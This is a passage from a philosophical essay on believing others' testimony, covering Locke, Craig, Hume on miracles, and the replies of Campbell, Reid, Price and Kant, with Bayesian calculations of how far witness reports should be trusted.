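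Locke gives no numbers, but we can illustrate his rule with some. Suppose each person in a chain has a 0.9 chance of giving the story correctly, and one person's mistakes don't affect another's. The chance that they all give it correctly is the product of their separate chances. For three people that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. It falls to about 0.59 for five people and below a half for seven. The story may still be more likely true than false, because the event may have been likely anyway and a garbled report can be true by luck.

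Locke can apply this rule and still be certain about Caesar, because many historians report his life and none contradicts them. If three separate chains of three people carry the same story, the chance that at least one chain is sound is about 0.98. But the chains have to be separate, because Locke says that hundreds of authors who all copy one witness add nothing to that witness's testimony.

In 1699 the Scottish mathematician John Craig tried to calculate how fast testimony weakens and when the story of Christ would cease to be credible. His Latin treatise, translated into French as *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*, defines probability in nearly the same words as Locke. Craig assumes that all witnesses are equally trustworthy and that each original witness contributes one unit of probability. Each oral retelling subtracts a tenth of a unit, so a story from one witness has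 no probability left when it reaches the eleventh person in the chain. (If each retelling instead removed a tenth of the remaining probability, about 0.35 would be left.) The passage of time reduces the probability further. With four original witnesses, a purely oral report of Christ would have lost all credibility by about the year 800.

Craig counted written testimony as ten times as strong as spoken testimony, so the four Gospels began with 40 units. He calculated that 28 were left in 1696, which made the Gospels as credible as the spoken word of 28 disciples would have been in Christ's time. He expected the rest to run out 3,150 years after Christ's birth. In Luke's Gospel, Christ asks whether he will find faith on earth when he returns. Craig concluded from this that Christ had to return before the units ran out, but probably not long before.

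Craig's units can exceed one, so they are not probabilities in the modern sense. MacTutor's *John Craig* reports the historian Stephen Stigler's suggestion that we read them as the logarithm of a ratio, namely how likely the testimony would be if the story were true divided by how likely it would be if the story were false. At zero, the testimony would be equally likely either way and would give no reason to believe the story. This reading makes sense of adding up independent witnesses, but it does not justify the amounts Craig subtracts, which he assumed.

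Hume faced a similar problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he explained belief as the liveliness of an idea. As UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains, a long chain of testimony separates Caesar's contemporaries from today's readers, so the liveliness should fade with each link until nobody can believe any ancient history. In *Section XIII* of Book 1, Part 3, Hume replies that the links are nearly all alike, because each depends on the faithfulness of copyists and printers. The mind "runs easily along them" without considering each one separately, so a long chain of this kind weakens belief no more than a much shorter chain of dissimilar links.

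Hume attacks the assumption that every link in the chain adds a separate doubt. But his reply explains why people still believe in Caesar and leaves open whether they should. Suppose my only doubt is whether copyists in general are faithful, and I put the chance that they are at 0.9. After a hundred successive copies, the chance that the story has survived is still 0.9, because the same doubt covers every copy. If each copyist instead has a separate one-in-ten chance of spoiling the story, its chance of surviving a hundred copies is about 3 in 100,000. This is true even if the copyists are all alike, because each can still err independently. A better defence of ancient history is that serious errors are rarer than this and that scholars can compare manuscripts. If only one copy in a thousand goes wrong, the story has about a 0.9 chance of surviving a hundred copies.

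Hume's reply does little to undermine Craig's date, because copying hardly matters in Craig's calculation. By 1696, copying had reduced the Gospels' credibility by less than a tenth of a unit, while time had reduced it by more than eleven. With losses from copying alone, their credibility would have lasted about 800,000 years. Craig made suspicion grow with the square of the time, as though a steady force acted on the mind the way gravity acts on a falling stone, but he gives no good reason to think suspicion works like this. Old evidence does get harder to check as witnesses die and documents perish, but a well-kept manuscript does not become less credible just because it gets older.

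### Who has time to examine anything?

Locke concedes the obvious objection that nobody could examine most of what they believe. He asks who has "the leisure, patience, and means" to collect all the proofs for most of his opinions, and says we have to take sides anyway because we cannot put off the business of life. Even people who once examined a question carefully usually remember only their conclusion and have to rely on what he calls the testimony of their memories.

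In his chapter on error, Locke describes labourers who spend all their time earning enough to feed themselves and their children. He thinks it as unreasonable to expect wide learning from them as to expect a packhorse that walks only one lane to market to know the geography of the country. Other people, he says, have the evidence but lack the skill to weigh it. He blames only those who have the leisure and ability to examine the evidence but do not bother. In the twentieth century, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that even experts must trust one another.

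Locke is less forgiving about religion, because he thinks nobody is too busy to give some thought to his soul. This is hard to reconcile with his account of the labourers. He has just said that people without leisure, books and languages cannot collect the testimony behind most of the propositions that society considers most important, and those propositions surely include the claims of a religion with an ancient history.

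Locke's main conclusion is that, because almost everyone holds opinions without proof, nobody should expect others to drop theirs as soon as they meet an argument they cannot answer. He thinks people who have not examined their own beliefs are especially unfit to impose them on others.

After these concessions, Locke cannot defend relying on one's own reason on the ground that it makes one right more often. The transplant patient could go wrong about fexofenadine by reasoning for herself, and she would do better to ask her pharmacist. But she must still judge for herself whom to ask. Locke compares people who must accept the religion of their country to patients who swallow a quack's pills without knowing what is in them. He thinks the believers are worse off, because they are not free to refuse the pills or to choose their physician. A patient who chooses her own doctor can ask Locke's questions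 about the doctor's honesty and skill, and about whether other doctors disagree, without examining medicine itself. She can also take advice about doctors, but then she has to judge the adviser.

Using one's own reason also matters for understanding. The man who took the geometer's word will not see why the triangle on the globe is different until he works through the proof, even if he trusts the geometer to show him where to look. I think Locke's view of the sciences is right as a claim about this kind of understanding. His further claim, that the man does not even know the theorem, is much weaker, because it depends on a standard of certainty so strict that the patient cannot know in the afternoon that the pharmacist she saw that morning is still alive.

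## Hume: trust in witnesses as reasoning from experience

Locke treated belief in other people's reports as a substitute for knowledge. Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), agreed that such belief should be only as strong as its evidence. But he thought that everything we believe about the world, beyond what we now perceive or remember, rests on the same sort of evidence. He gives his main account of testimony in section X, on miracles, but the first part of that section applies to any report.

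Hume starts from the claim that we learn about causes from experience. Someone new to the world who saw one billiard ball rolling towards another could not work out from the look of the balls what would happen next. For all they could tell, both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back. We expect the second ball to move because we have seen it happen before.

Hume argues that our trust in what people say rests on experience, as do our other inferences from one fact to another. Suppose a neighbour tells me that the bridge is closed. Nothing in her sentence guarantees that it is, since she could have said the same words if she were lying or mistaken. I believe her because reports usually turn out to match the facts. Experience has also taught us that most people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying, which helps to explain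 the match. We give no weight to the word of a man who is delirious or known for lying. Some readers might not want to call this reasoning from cause and effect, but Hume says he will "not dispute about a word".

### Weighing one experience against another

Experience can mislead even a careful person. A man who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well, but he may still get rained on. Hume says he has no right to complain, because experience had already taught him that June weather varies. Hume concludes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence." Where experience has been uniform, the wise man expects the event with full assurance, and Hume calls such experience a proof. Where it has been mixed, he subtracts the smaller number of cases on one side from the larger number on the other and believes in proportion to the difference. Hume calls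 this weaker result a probability.

Hume says that a hundred cases against fifty leave us with a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one give "a pretty strong degree of assurance". Subtracting the smaller number from the larger leaves 50 in the first example and 99 in the second. But subtraction cannot be the whole rule. If I check 150 of one neighbour's reports and find 100 true and 50 false, and check 50 of another's and find them all true, subtraction leaves 50 for both. Yet Hume would plainly have me trust the second neighbour more.

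We can repair this by dividing the remainder by the number of cases. The first neighbour then scores 50/150, or one third, and the second scores 1. Hume's example of a hundred against one scores 99/101, or about 0.98. A source that was right exactly half the time would score zero, which seems correct for a yes-or-no question, because its answer would give me no reason to lean either way. But a stranger who has told me only one thing, which was true, also scores 1, and Hume says elsewhere in the *Enquiry* that a single experiment, however accurate, does not entitle us to a general rule. So both the proportion of successes and the number of trials matter, and he never says how to combine them.

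Hume also says little about what we should count. He says testimony is a proof or a probability, depending on how constantly a particular kind of report has accompanied a particular kind of fact. But my neighbour's remark about the bridge is a report by her, a report about traffic and a report by somebody with nothing to gain, and I may have a different record for each. Hume gives the example of country towns, where two young people of similar rank cannot meet twice before the whole neighbourhood says they are engaged, because people enjoy being first with such news. Sensible people therefore ignore these stories until they have better evidence. So my neighbour may be a poor source on engagements even if she is an excellent one on bridges.

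Hume says we should be suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, who are few or of doubtful character, who have an interest in what they say, or who speak with hesitation or with "too violent asseverations". Locke's list also covered number, honesty and contradiction, but he put more weight on the witness's skill, and Hume adds the manner of speaking. The main difference is that, for Hume, we learn each item on the list from experience. If people who hesitated turned out to be right more often than people who did not, we ought to count hesitation in a witness's favour.

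The rule extends easily to experts, though Hume speaks here of eyewitnesses and spectators, not experts. The transplant patient's pharmacist did not see grapefruit juice disable an enzyme. But his warnings are a kind of report, and the patient or somebody else can compare them with a kind of fact, namely which combinations of food and drug are harmful.

### When the report is strange

Besides our experience of witnesses, Hume considers our experience of the kind of event reported. If someone reports a thing that we have seldom or never met with, our experience of honest witnesses gives us reason to believe the report, while our experience of the world gives us reason to doubt it, and each reason weakens the other. The Romans had a proverb for this, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". Cato was famous for his integrity, so the proverb means that a story can be too unlikely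 to believe even from an honest witness.

Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", since the accounts described natural conditions he had never met and resembled nothing he had seen, so he needed very strong testimony to accept them. But frost did not contradict his experience. In a note, Hume explains that people in Sumatra have always seen water as a liquid in their own climate but have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there.

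The note distinguishes doubting a report from rejecting it as false. A prince who withholds belief and asks for more witnesses follows the rule, but Locke's king of Siam, who was sure that the Dutch ambassador was lying, went further than it allows.

Hume's note also suggests that comparing ice to cooled wax would not have helped the king much. Wax stiffens gradually as it cools, whereas water stays perfectly liquid until it hardens at the freezing point, so Hume thinks a rational person arguing from analogy would not expect ice. He may exaggerate, since a tropical listener has seen other sudden changes, such as water coming to the boil. Even so, some facts cannot be guessed from what a person already knows, and someone who stays at home can learn them only from a witness.

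Miracles are the extreme case. Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and uniform experience establishes such laws, so even a perfect witness's testimony would set one proof against another. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. When somebody says he saw a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the person is deceiving him or has been deceived, or that the event really happened. He then rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

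Suppose a truthful friend with good eyesight tells me there is a cat in my apple tree, and on another day that there is a tiger in it. I believe her about the cat at once, but about the tiger I wonder whether she is joking or saw a large ginger cat in bad light, because either would be less surprising than a tiger. Her track record is the same on both days, so it cannot settle by itself how far to believe a particular report. I also need a rough idea of the base rate, which is how common tigers in apple trees are before anyone reports one. Hume describes in words how to weigh the two, and later writers turned this into a calculation.

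Hume thought that testimony could sometimes outweigh long experience. In the second part of section X he imagines that all authors, in all languages, agree that total darkness covered the earth for eight days from the first of January 1600, and that travellers bring back the same tradition from every country. He says philosophers ought then to accept the darkness as certain. He next imagines that every historian of England agrees that Queen Elizabeth died on that same date, lay buried for a month, and then came back and ruled for three more years. Hume would believe that people had announced her death, but he would call the death a pretence. He says that nature offers many analogies for decay and dissolution, which make a great darkness less improbable, whereas trickery and foolishness are so common that he would sooner suspect any amount of them than accept a resurrection. It is not obvious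 that an eight-day darkness is so much easier to believe. But the two cases show that, under his rule, the verdict depends on what else could have produced the testimony, even when there is an enormous amount of it.

### How people actually believe

In *Of Knowledge and Probability*, the third part of the first book of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that people believe others more readily than they should. He calls this credulity the most widespread and obvious weakness in human nature. Experience is the proper standard for judging testimony, he says, but people seldom keep to it, and they accept stories of ghosts and enchantments that contradict what they see every day.

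Hume uses resemblance to explain why we trust testimony too readily. Most effects do not look like their causes. We infer fire from smoke, for example, though smoke does not look like a flame. But a report gives the hearer an idea that resembles the fact it reports, so Hume says that testimony is an image of the fact as well as an effect of it. The hearer passes from the image to the fact too quickly and overrates the connection between what people think and what is true.

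In the *Enquiry* Hume adds a different cause of credulity. Surprise and wonder are pleasant, so people tend to believe whatever causes them. They therefore apply the rule unevenly, rejecting a story that is somewhat unusual but accepting one that is utterly absurd because it is absurd. Even those who cannot quite believe such a story enjoy passing it on. The first explanation would make people credulous about dull reports as well as exciting ones, while the second applies only to marvels, so they could both be true.

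In section X, Hume says that if experience had not shown people to have decent memories and some regard for truth, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony." As a claim about psychology, this is hard to reconcile with the *Treatise*. If people believe far more than experience warrants, something else produces part of their confidence, and they might well have had that part without experience. A small child, for example, believes her mother long before she has checked any of her mother's statements against the facts.

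The sentence is still defensible as a claim about what testimony deserves. Later in the same section Hume says that only experience "gives authority to human testimony", and people can believe a report that has no authority. The inductive account of testimony needs only this claim about authority. It could be true even if nobody ever learned to trust by counting cases, as long as the cases are what would justify the trust.

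But Hume has to say why anyone should follow the rule, since he argues elsewhere that no argument can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Any argument from experience would assume what it was meant to prove. In section X he sets this problem aside and appeals to a maxim "by which we commonly conduct ourselves", that what we have found to be most usual is always most probable. The credulous man follows this maxim when he buys a horse or plans a journey. He drops it only for marvels, so Hume can accuse him of inconsistency without proving that nature is uniform.

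### Whose experience?

Hume writes of "our observation" that reports match facts, but does not say whether he means each hearer's own observation or everyone's combined. On the usual reading he means the hearer's own, which makes him the founder of reductionism. Traiger (2010), in *Experience and Testimony in Hume's Philosophy*, argues that this reading depends on too narrow a view of Hume's theory of ideas. On Traiger's account, Hume appeals to shared experience, and his standards for testimony are social rather than reductionist.

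The passage on miracles gives Traiger some support. Hume says there that nobody has observed a dead man come to life "in any age or country". Nearly all of the experience behind this claim reached him through other people's words, and critics later charged him with arguing in a circle.

A note in section IX suggests an order that fits the usual reading better. Hume lists reasons why some people reason better than others, including that books and conversation enlarge a person's experience after "we have acquired a confidence in human testimony". On this reading, a hearer first learns from a few cases of her own that people are mostly truthful, and then relies on that finding to learn from other people's experience. Hume does not say how many cases she needs, and the transplant patient has personally checked only a little advice.

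### Is a belief of this kind second best?

Locke and Hume both say that belief should be in proportion to evidence and that a strange event calls for better witnesses. Locke exempts miracles that suit God's purposes from the rule about witnesses. Hume rejects this exemption and says that religious stories need more suspicion than others, because people have so often invented them.

Locke treats our own experience and other people's testimony as two grounds of probability, while Hume makes the second depend on the first. For Hume, testimony counts as evidence because experience has shown that it usually matches the facts. He can therefore weigh the reliability of a witness against the likelihood of the event reported, since he judges both from experience.

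Locke and Hume disagree mainly about the standard that such beliefs fall short of. Locke measures them against what a person perceives when she follows a proof. Hume accepts that standard in mathematics, where he too thinks we can reach certainty by tracing how our ideas are related. But he denies that there is anything like it for matters of fact, since nobody sees that bread must nourish or that a billiard ball must move when another hits it. The pharmacologist who measured cyclosporine levels and the patient who heard about them are both reasoning from past experience of which things occur together.

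Locke might reply that he had already conceded most of this, since he thought that we know very little about how bodies work and that probability has to guide us nearly everywhere. But he still measured probability against a kind of seeing and found it lacking. He called it a twilight state suited to our condition, and offered it as a consolation for our ignorance. Hume thinks good reasoning about facts consists in judging what is probable, and he can say that a belief about the world is no worse for lacking a perception that nobody has ever had.

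Testimony is still often weaker evidence than sight. Hume opens section X with an argument he admires from the clergyman John Tillotson, that the apostles' evidence for what they witnessed was no better than the evidence of their senses and must have weakened as it passed to their disciples. A reader of the apostles therefore has weaker evidence than they had. But a trustworthy witness who stood close to an event can give me better evidence than my own glimpse of it from a distant window, and then, by Hume's rule, I should believe the witness.

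### What Hume implies about understanding

Section X is about belief and barely discusses understanding. Hume comes closest to the subject in his example of the eight days' darkness, where he says that philosophers, once they have accepted on testimony that the darkness happened, "ought to search for the causes". Witnesses can establish that the sky went dark without explaining why.

In section IV of the *Enquiry*, Hume explains how far he thinks such a search can go. Human reason can at most trace many particular effects back to a few general causes, such as gravity, elasticity, the way the parts of bodies hold together, and the way one body moves another by striking it. He thinks we will probably never find out what explains these causes. The most perfect natural philosophy, he says, "only staves off our ignorance a little longer".

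Section VII gives the reason. However closely we examine one event following another, we never perceive anything in the first that forces the second to happen. Events seem "conjoined, but never connected". Hume therefore defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. When we say that a vibrating string causes a sound, we mean that such vibrations have always been followed by such sounds, or that on noticing the vibration the mind at once expects the sound. He sometimes writes as though bodies had secret powers, and scholars still argue about whether he believed in them, but on either reading we cannot perceive such powers.

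On this view, knowing some regularities still gives more understanding than knowing others. Hume compares a peasant and a watchmaker looking at a stopped clock. The peasant can say only that it does not usually go right. The watchmaker knows that the same force in the spring always has the same effect on the wheels, and he finds the grain of dust that stopped them. He understands the stoppage far better, since he can repair the clock and predict what dust would do to another. But he understands it by finding a steadier regularity inside the case. He perceives no more necessity between the spring and the wheels than the peasant does between winding the clock and hearing it tick.

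We can infer from Hume's texts, although he never draws the conclusion himself, that a source whose workings we cannot see differs from any other cause only in degree, because our ignorance begins sooner. The patient knows that her pharmacist's warnings have been sound, but she knows nothing of how he arrives at them, just as she cannot see the works of the clock when its case is shut. Every cause is hidden in this way at some depth. Someone who explains the grapefruit effect goes from the juice to the enzyme and from the enzyme to the chemistry, and ends with facts about matter that he can state but cannot explain.

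Hume's treatment of human action supports this. He describes a condemned prisoner who counts on the firmness of his guards just as he counts on the working of the axe, and who would rather work on the stone walls than on the gaoler's character. The prisoner can see neither into the gaoler's mind nor what holds the stones together. If hidden workings were enough reason to distrust a source, they would also be enough reason to distrust bread, since Hume thinks we cannot learn through the senses or reason what in it nourishes us.

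The strongest reply is that all of this is true but has nothing to do with understanding. A person who knows that a source's reports match the facts has learned about a regularity between reports and facts, but nothing about why the facts hold. The patient may have the best possible evidence that her pharmacist is never wrong about fruit juice and still learn nothing from it about her intestine.

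Hume's own account of causes counts against a reply his followers might make, that explanations also consist of regularities and so the patient already has something of the same sort. He explains his definition of a cause by saying that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The extra cyclosporine would not have reached the patient's blood if the juice had not disabled the enzyme, but it would still have got there if the pharmacist had kept quiet and she had drunk the juice. The pharmacist's warning is a sign of the danger, not a cause of it. So even if causation is only regularity, someone who wants to know why a thing happens needs the regularities that its own causes belong to.

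The two regularities also differ in use. Hume says the only immediate use of the sciences is to teach us to control future events "by their causes". The patient can control a good deal with a reliable adviser, and may do it better than by reasoning for herself. But she has to go back to him with every new question, and if he retires she has only the answers he has already given her.

The reply does not refute the inference as a claim about belief. If a source's reports have matched the facts, its hidden workings are no special reason to distrust it. The reply also shows that knowing how a source works would not be enough to understand what it tells us. Suppose the patient could follow every step of her pharmacist's thinking and found that he had remembered the warning from a leaflet. She would know why he told her to avoid the juice, but she still wouldn't know what the juice does.

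## Replies to Hume: Campbell, Price, Reid, Kant and Shepherd

Several clergymen replied to Hume's essay on miracles. In the best replies, they argued more generally that Hume was wrong about where our trust in other people comes from, or about how to weigh a report against the unlikelihood of what it reports.

### Trust before experience

George Campbell, a minister and the head of Marischal College in Aberdeen, argued in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762) that we believe what people tell us before we have any experience of whether they tell the truth. Small children believe almost everything, and become more careful as they encounter lies and mistakes. Campbell says that if trust came from experience, as Hume held, children would start out suspicious and become more trusting with age.

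Campbell understands Hume to hold that a stranger's report counts for nothing until experience supports it. Campbell himself holds that there is a strong presumption in the report's favour until experience refutes it, which makes him an early defender of the default-trust account.

Campbell, like other critics, also accused Hume of arguing in a circle. He distinguished personal experience, which comes from a person's own memory, from derived experience, which comes from other people's reports. Hume claimed that no one in any age or country had seen a dead man come back to life, and only derived experience could cover so much. Hume was therefore judging testimony by experience that itself came from testimony. He can escape the circle if checking a few reports himself entitles him to trust the rest.

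Reid, who belonged to the same philosophical society in Aberdeen as Campbell, held in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764) that God had given people two tendencies that fit each other. The first, the principle of veracity, is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey what we really think. Reid thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. The second, the principle of credulity, is "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others ..."

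Like Campbell, Reid argued that if credulity came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grow, but it is strongest in children. He added that if nature had left us neutral about testimony, we would believe nothing until we had examined it, and most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they are told. He compared a child's reason to an infant who has to be carried before she can walk. Later the child learns to suspect some testimony and reject some, though she still has to rely on what other people tell her all her life.

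Reid did not want adults to believe everything. He said that the witnesses' character, their number and the unlikelihood that they had colluded could make testimony far stronger than it is by nature. Hume would have accepted these as reasons. He and Reid disagree about reports that come with neither such support nor any reason for doubt. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* restates Reid's idea as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which each person learns to override in certain circumstances. Since people learn different exceptions, two hearers can respond differently to the same report.

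The argument from childhood is weaker than it looks. Suppose a two-year-old has heard her mother say that the soup is hot, that the dog is outside and that it is bedtime, and each statement was true. Her experience of testimony is small but uniform, and Hume says that uniform experience produces full assurance. By his own rule, then, she should trust most while she has met no lies. Only trust that came before the first confirmed report would count against him, and that is hard to observe in a child who is still learning what the words mean.

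### Can an instinct justify a belief?

Hume's best answer is to grant that the instinct exists. He had already called people's readiness to believe others a weakness. The instinct would explain why the child believes her mother without showing that she ought to, since it also makes her believe in ghosts when somebody tells her about them.

Campbell anticipates the objection that trust which comes before experience is unreasonable because nobody can account for it. He answers that Hume cannot account for his own assumption that similar causes will have similar effects, and that nobody can justify trusting a clear memory. Experience sometimes corrects our memories, but we could never have had that experience without first trusting memory, and Campbell thinks the same is true of testimony.

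Reid argued the same way against doubts about the senses. He asked why he should trust reason more than perception when both came "out of the same shop". Derek Brookes, who edited the 1997 edition of Reid's *Inquiry*, explains that any evidence that perception is reliable comes through perception. Descartes had tried to avoid this circularity by proving that a good God made our faculties, but the proof relies on reasoning, which is one of those faculties. If we may trust reasoning without first showing it to be reliable, we need a special reason to refuse to trust the others.

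This is a good reply to anyone who demands that we prove testimony reliable before we believe it. Hume cannot make that demand, because his own method would fail it. But testimony differs from memory in a way that helps him. A person with no memory could not learn from experience at all, whereas a person who distrusted everyone could still learn that fire burns and bread nourishes. She would know very little, but she could use that knowledge to test what people told her. If most of what they said turned out false, the instinct Reid describes would give her no reason to believe them.

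Price looked for a better basis for trust than instinct. He said a single conversation can convince us that a man is honest, even if we have never checked anything he has said. He added that we feel a regard for truth in ourselves and conclude that other reasonable beings must have it too. Hume could reply that we learn from experience what an honest manner looks like, and that we also feel the temptation to lie in ourselves.

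### The ferry

In his most famous example, Campbell imagines living near a ferry that he knows has crossed the river and returned safely a thousand times. A stranger gravely tells him that the boat has sunk, and says he watched from the bank as the current carried the passengers away. Campbell says that anyone with common sense would think this probable. But if he followed Hume's rule for weighing evidence, he would set two thousand safe crossings against one stranger's word and conclude that the story was false.

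He objects that the crossings and the report are different kinds of thing, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Doing so would be like saying that eleven pence is more than seven pounds because eleven is more than seven. The safe crossings also don't contradict the stranger's report, since a boat can cross safely two thousand times and then sink.

Campbell then describes what would change his mind. He might meet a second man from the ferry who saw everyone land safely, and then others who agreed with the second man. Or he might hear that the first man was notorious for frightening strangers with invented disasters. Either discovery would do more to change his mind than fifty thousand further safe crossings.

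Campbell goes too far when he adds that earlier crossings hardly matter once witnesses disagree, so that the chances are even after the second man's report. If the two men are equally trustworthy, their reports cancel out, and the boat's excellent record is still a strong reason to think that it landed. Campbell considers this objection and answers that people do not think this way. He may be right, but he had set out to show how they should reason.

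### Price's arithmetic

Richard Price, a dissenting minister who knew a good deal of mathematics, thought that Campbell had not found Hume's real mistake. He made his case in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price had been a friend of Thomas Bayes, another minister, and had published Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died.

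Price's main target was Hume's maxim that we should believe a report only if its falsehood would be more improbable than the event. Price says that almost any ordinary fact is extremely improbable before we hear of it. In a lottery of 50,000 tickets, the chance of drawing them in any particular order is 1 in 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 50,000, yet we believe whoever tells us the order. He also imagines a newspaper that tells the truth two times in three and reports nine unusual events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets. If we rejected all nine reports because such events are rarer than newspaper errors, we would reject six true ones.

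Price concluded that an event's improbability does not in itself weaken testimony for it. Suppose a man draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 67 white and 33 black, and an honest witness who mistakes the color one time in ten says it is black. Price gives her report a 90% probability of being true, and he would give it the same probability if the heap held 90 white balls and 10 black, or 99 white and one black.

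We can check this with what is now called Bayes' theorem, though Earman points out that later writers gave it its present form. In words, we take all the occasions on which the witness would make this report and ask in what share of them it would be true. In symbols, if E is the event and R the report,

P(E | R) = P(R | E) × P(E) ÷ [P(R | E) × P(E) + P(R | not E) × P(not E)].

Here P(E) is the base rate, P(R | E) is the chance of getting the report if the event happened, and P(R | not E) is the chance of getting it if the event did not happen. For Price's three heaps the answers are about 82%, 50% and 8%. Price was right about the lottery but wrong about the balls.

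### Two sources that are right 99 times in 100

Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery of a million tickets and is right 99 times in 100. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to print any of the other numbers. This morning it prints 297,413.

In 100 million such draws, ticket 297,413 wins about 100 times, and the newspaper reports 99 of those wins correctly. In the other 99,999,900 draws, the newspaper makes 999,999 mistakes, spread over 999,999 wrong numbers, so it names 297,413 by mistake about once. It is therefore right in 99 of the 100 draws in which it names this ticket. This makes the report 99% probable, although the ticket's chance of winning was one in a million before anyone read the newspaper.

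Now suppose a witness answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rare event happened today. She too is right 99 times in 100, whether the true answer is yes or no. The event happens on one day in 10,000, and she says it happened today.

In a million days, the event happens on 100, and she says yes on 99 of them. It doesn't happen on the other 999,900 days, but she wrongly says yes on 1% of those, which is 9,999. Only 99 of her 10,098 yes answers are true, so the probability that a given yes is true is about 1%.

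The two cases differ in how many wrong reports are possible. The newspaper could print any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it rarely prints 297,413 by mistake. Adding tickets to the lottery makes this one less likely to win, but it also makes the newspaper less likely to name it by mistake, and the two changes cancel. On a day when the event doesn't happen, the witness can give only one wrong answer, which is yes, so she makes no fewer false reports of the event if it becomes rarer.

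The lottery result depends on the assumption that the errors are evenly spread. If a lazy printer put ticket number 1 whenever he had lost the true result, the probability that a report of number 1 winning was true would be only about one in 10,000. Price saw this danger, and says we would at once believe that number 1500 came up first but would hesitate over number 1, though the two are equally likely. We would doubt a man who said he had heard the officials draw his own age, the day of the month and the year one after another. We would have no such reason for doubt if he gave us only the numbers and we noticed the coincidence ourselves.

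The distinction also explains what went wrong with Price's example of the newspaper and its nine unusual events. He assumed that two thirds of its reports of such events were true. If somebody has checked that figure, it already reflects the base rate. But a witness can be right on 99 days in 100 and still be wrong in 99 of every 100 reports of a rare event. Her record may consist mostly of correctly reporting that the event did not happen, which is little evidence that she is right when she reports that it did.

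Calculating the probabilities in the ferry example gives much the result Campbell wanted. Suppose the boat sinks once in 2,000 crossings, and that when it does, there is an even chance that a stranger will tell me. Few people invent shipwrecks, so suppose the chance that a stranger falsely reports a sinking after a safe crossing is one in 100,000. The report is then about 96% likely to be true. If the stranger is a known liar who tells this story after one safe crossing in a hundred, the probability falls to about 2%.

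### What is left of Hume's rule

In a friendly letter to Price, Hume called the argument new and ingenious "and perhaps solid", but asked for more time to judge it. In the 1768 edition of his essay, he weakened his claim that testimony for a miracle can never possibly amount to a probability, writing instead that it never has. Earman thinks Price may have prompted the change but does not find the evidence clear.

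The lottery example refutes subtraction, since by that method we would have to reject every result we read. Hume's maxim does better, provided that we compare the event with this particular falsehood. The newspaper had a one in 100 million chance of wrongly naming ticket 297,413, and the ticket had a one in a million chance of winning. The falsehood is less likely, so by Hume's maxim we should also believe the newspaper.

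The Roman proverb about Cato is also partly right. Earman shows that for any witness who can err or lie on a yes-or-no question, some event is rare enough that her word will not make it likely. But it does not follow that some event is so rare that no possible witness could make it likely. Price also noted that several witnesses may make an event likely when one cannot. If two people as accurate as the one above say yes, and their mistakes are independent, the event becomes about 49% probable. With three, it becomes about 99% probable.

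Earman warns that miracle reports need not fit either calculation exactly. An observer who says that a man walked on a lake could have mistaken an empty lake for one with a man on it, or could have seen a man held up by invisible wires. We need to know how often each mistake would produce this report, and we cannot learn that from Hume's general rule or Price's.

Bayes's work also supplies a way to combine the proportion of successes with the number of trials, which Hume left out. If we begin by treating every possible rate of truthfulness as equally likely, a source that has been right every time in *n* trials has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being right the next time. The chance is 2/3 for a stranger who has told me one true thing and 51/52 for a neighbour who has told me fifty. Neither is certainty, and Price used the same reasoning to deny that even a million uniform trials prove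 what will happen in the next one. Earman doubts that reason requires us to begin with equal chances, but some such starting point is needed before the number of trials can matter.

### Kant: whose understanding?

Immanuel Kant separated two kinds of testimony that the British writers mostly treated together, though he was not replying to Hume on miracles. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he told his readers to have the courage to use their own understanding. He complained that people find it comfortable to stay dependent, relying on a book in place of their own understanding, a pastor in place of their own conscience and a doctor to choose their diet.

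Kant blames people who could think for themselves but are too lazy or timid to do it. That need not include the transplant patient who gives up grapefruit juice because her pharmacist tells her to, although he seems to condemn her if the passage is read alone. Elsewhere he readily accepts testimony about experience. In a 1786 essay on what it means to orient oneself in thinking, he says that someone who has never been to Rome can say he knows, and doesn't merely believe, that the city exists. In his lectures on logic, published in 1800, he allows that another person's report of an experience can make us as certain as an experience of our own. Locke and Augustine both used the word "know" more strictly.

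Kant refuses to extend this to truths of reason, such as those of mathematics and philosophy. If I accept such a truth on authority, he calls my belief a prejudice. It does not matter who states a truth of reason, because the grounds for it are open to anyone who can think. A geometer has used a power that I also have, whereas a traveller to Rome has seen something that I cannot discover by thinking.

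The refusal is harsher than Locke's treatment of the man who took the geometer's word, since Locke allowed him a well-founded opinion. It also seems too harsh for practical purposes. A carpenter who uses Pythagoras' theorem to check a corner has excellent evidence that it is true, even if he has never seen a proof. Kant himself gives other people's opinions some weight here, because he recommends comparing our judgments with theirs as an outward test. If a good mathematician rejects my proof, I have a reason to check it again, though her rejection does not show me where the mistake is.

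Kant's point is stronger when applied to understanding. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he describes a student who has learned every definition and proof in the system of Christian Wolff, who had dominated German philosophy earlier in the century. If someone disputes one of the definitions, the student does not know where to find another. Kant compares him to a plaster cast of a living man. Everything the student has learned may be true, and he may be able to repeat every reason for it, but he can judge only what his teacher has already judged for him.

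### Shepherd: events and principles

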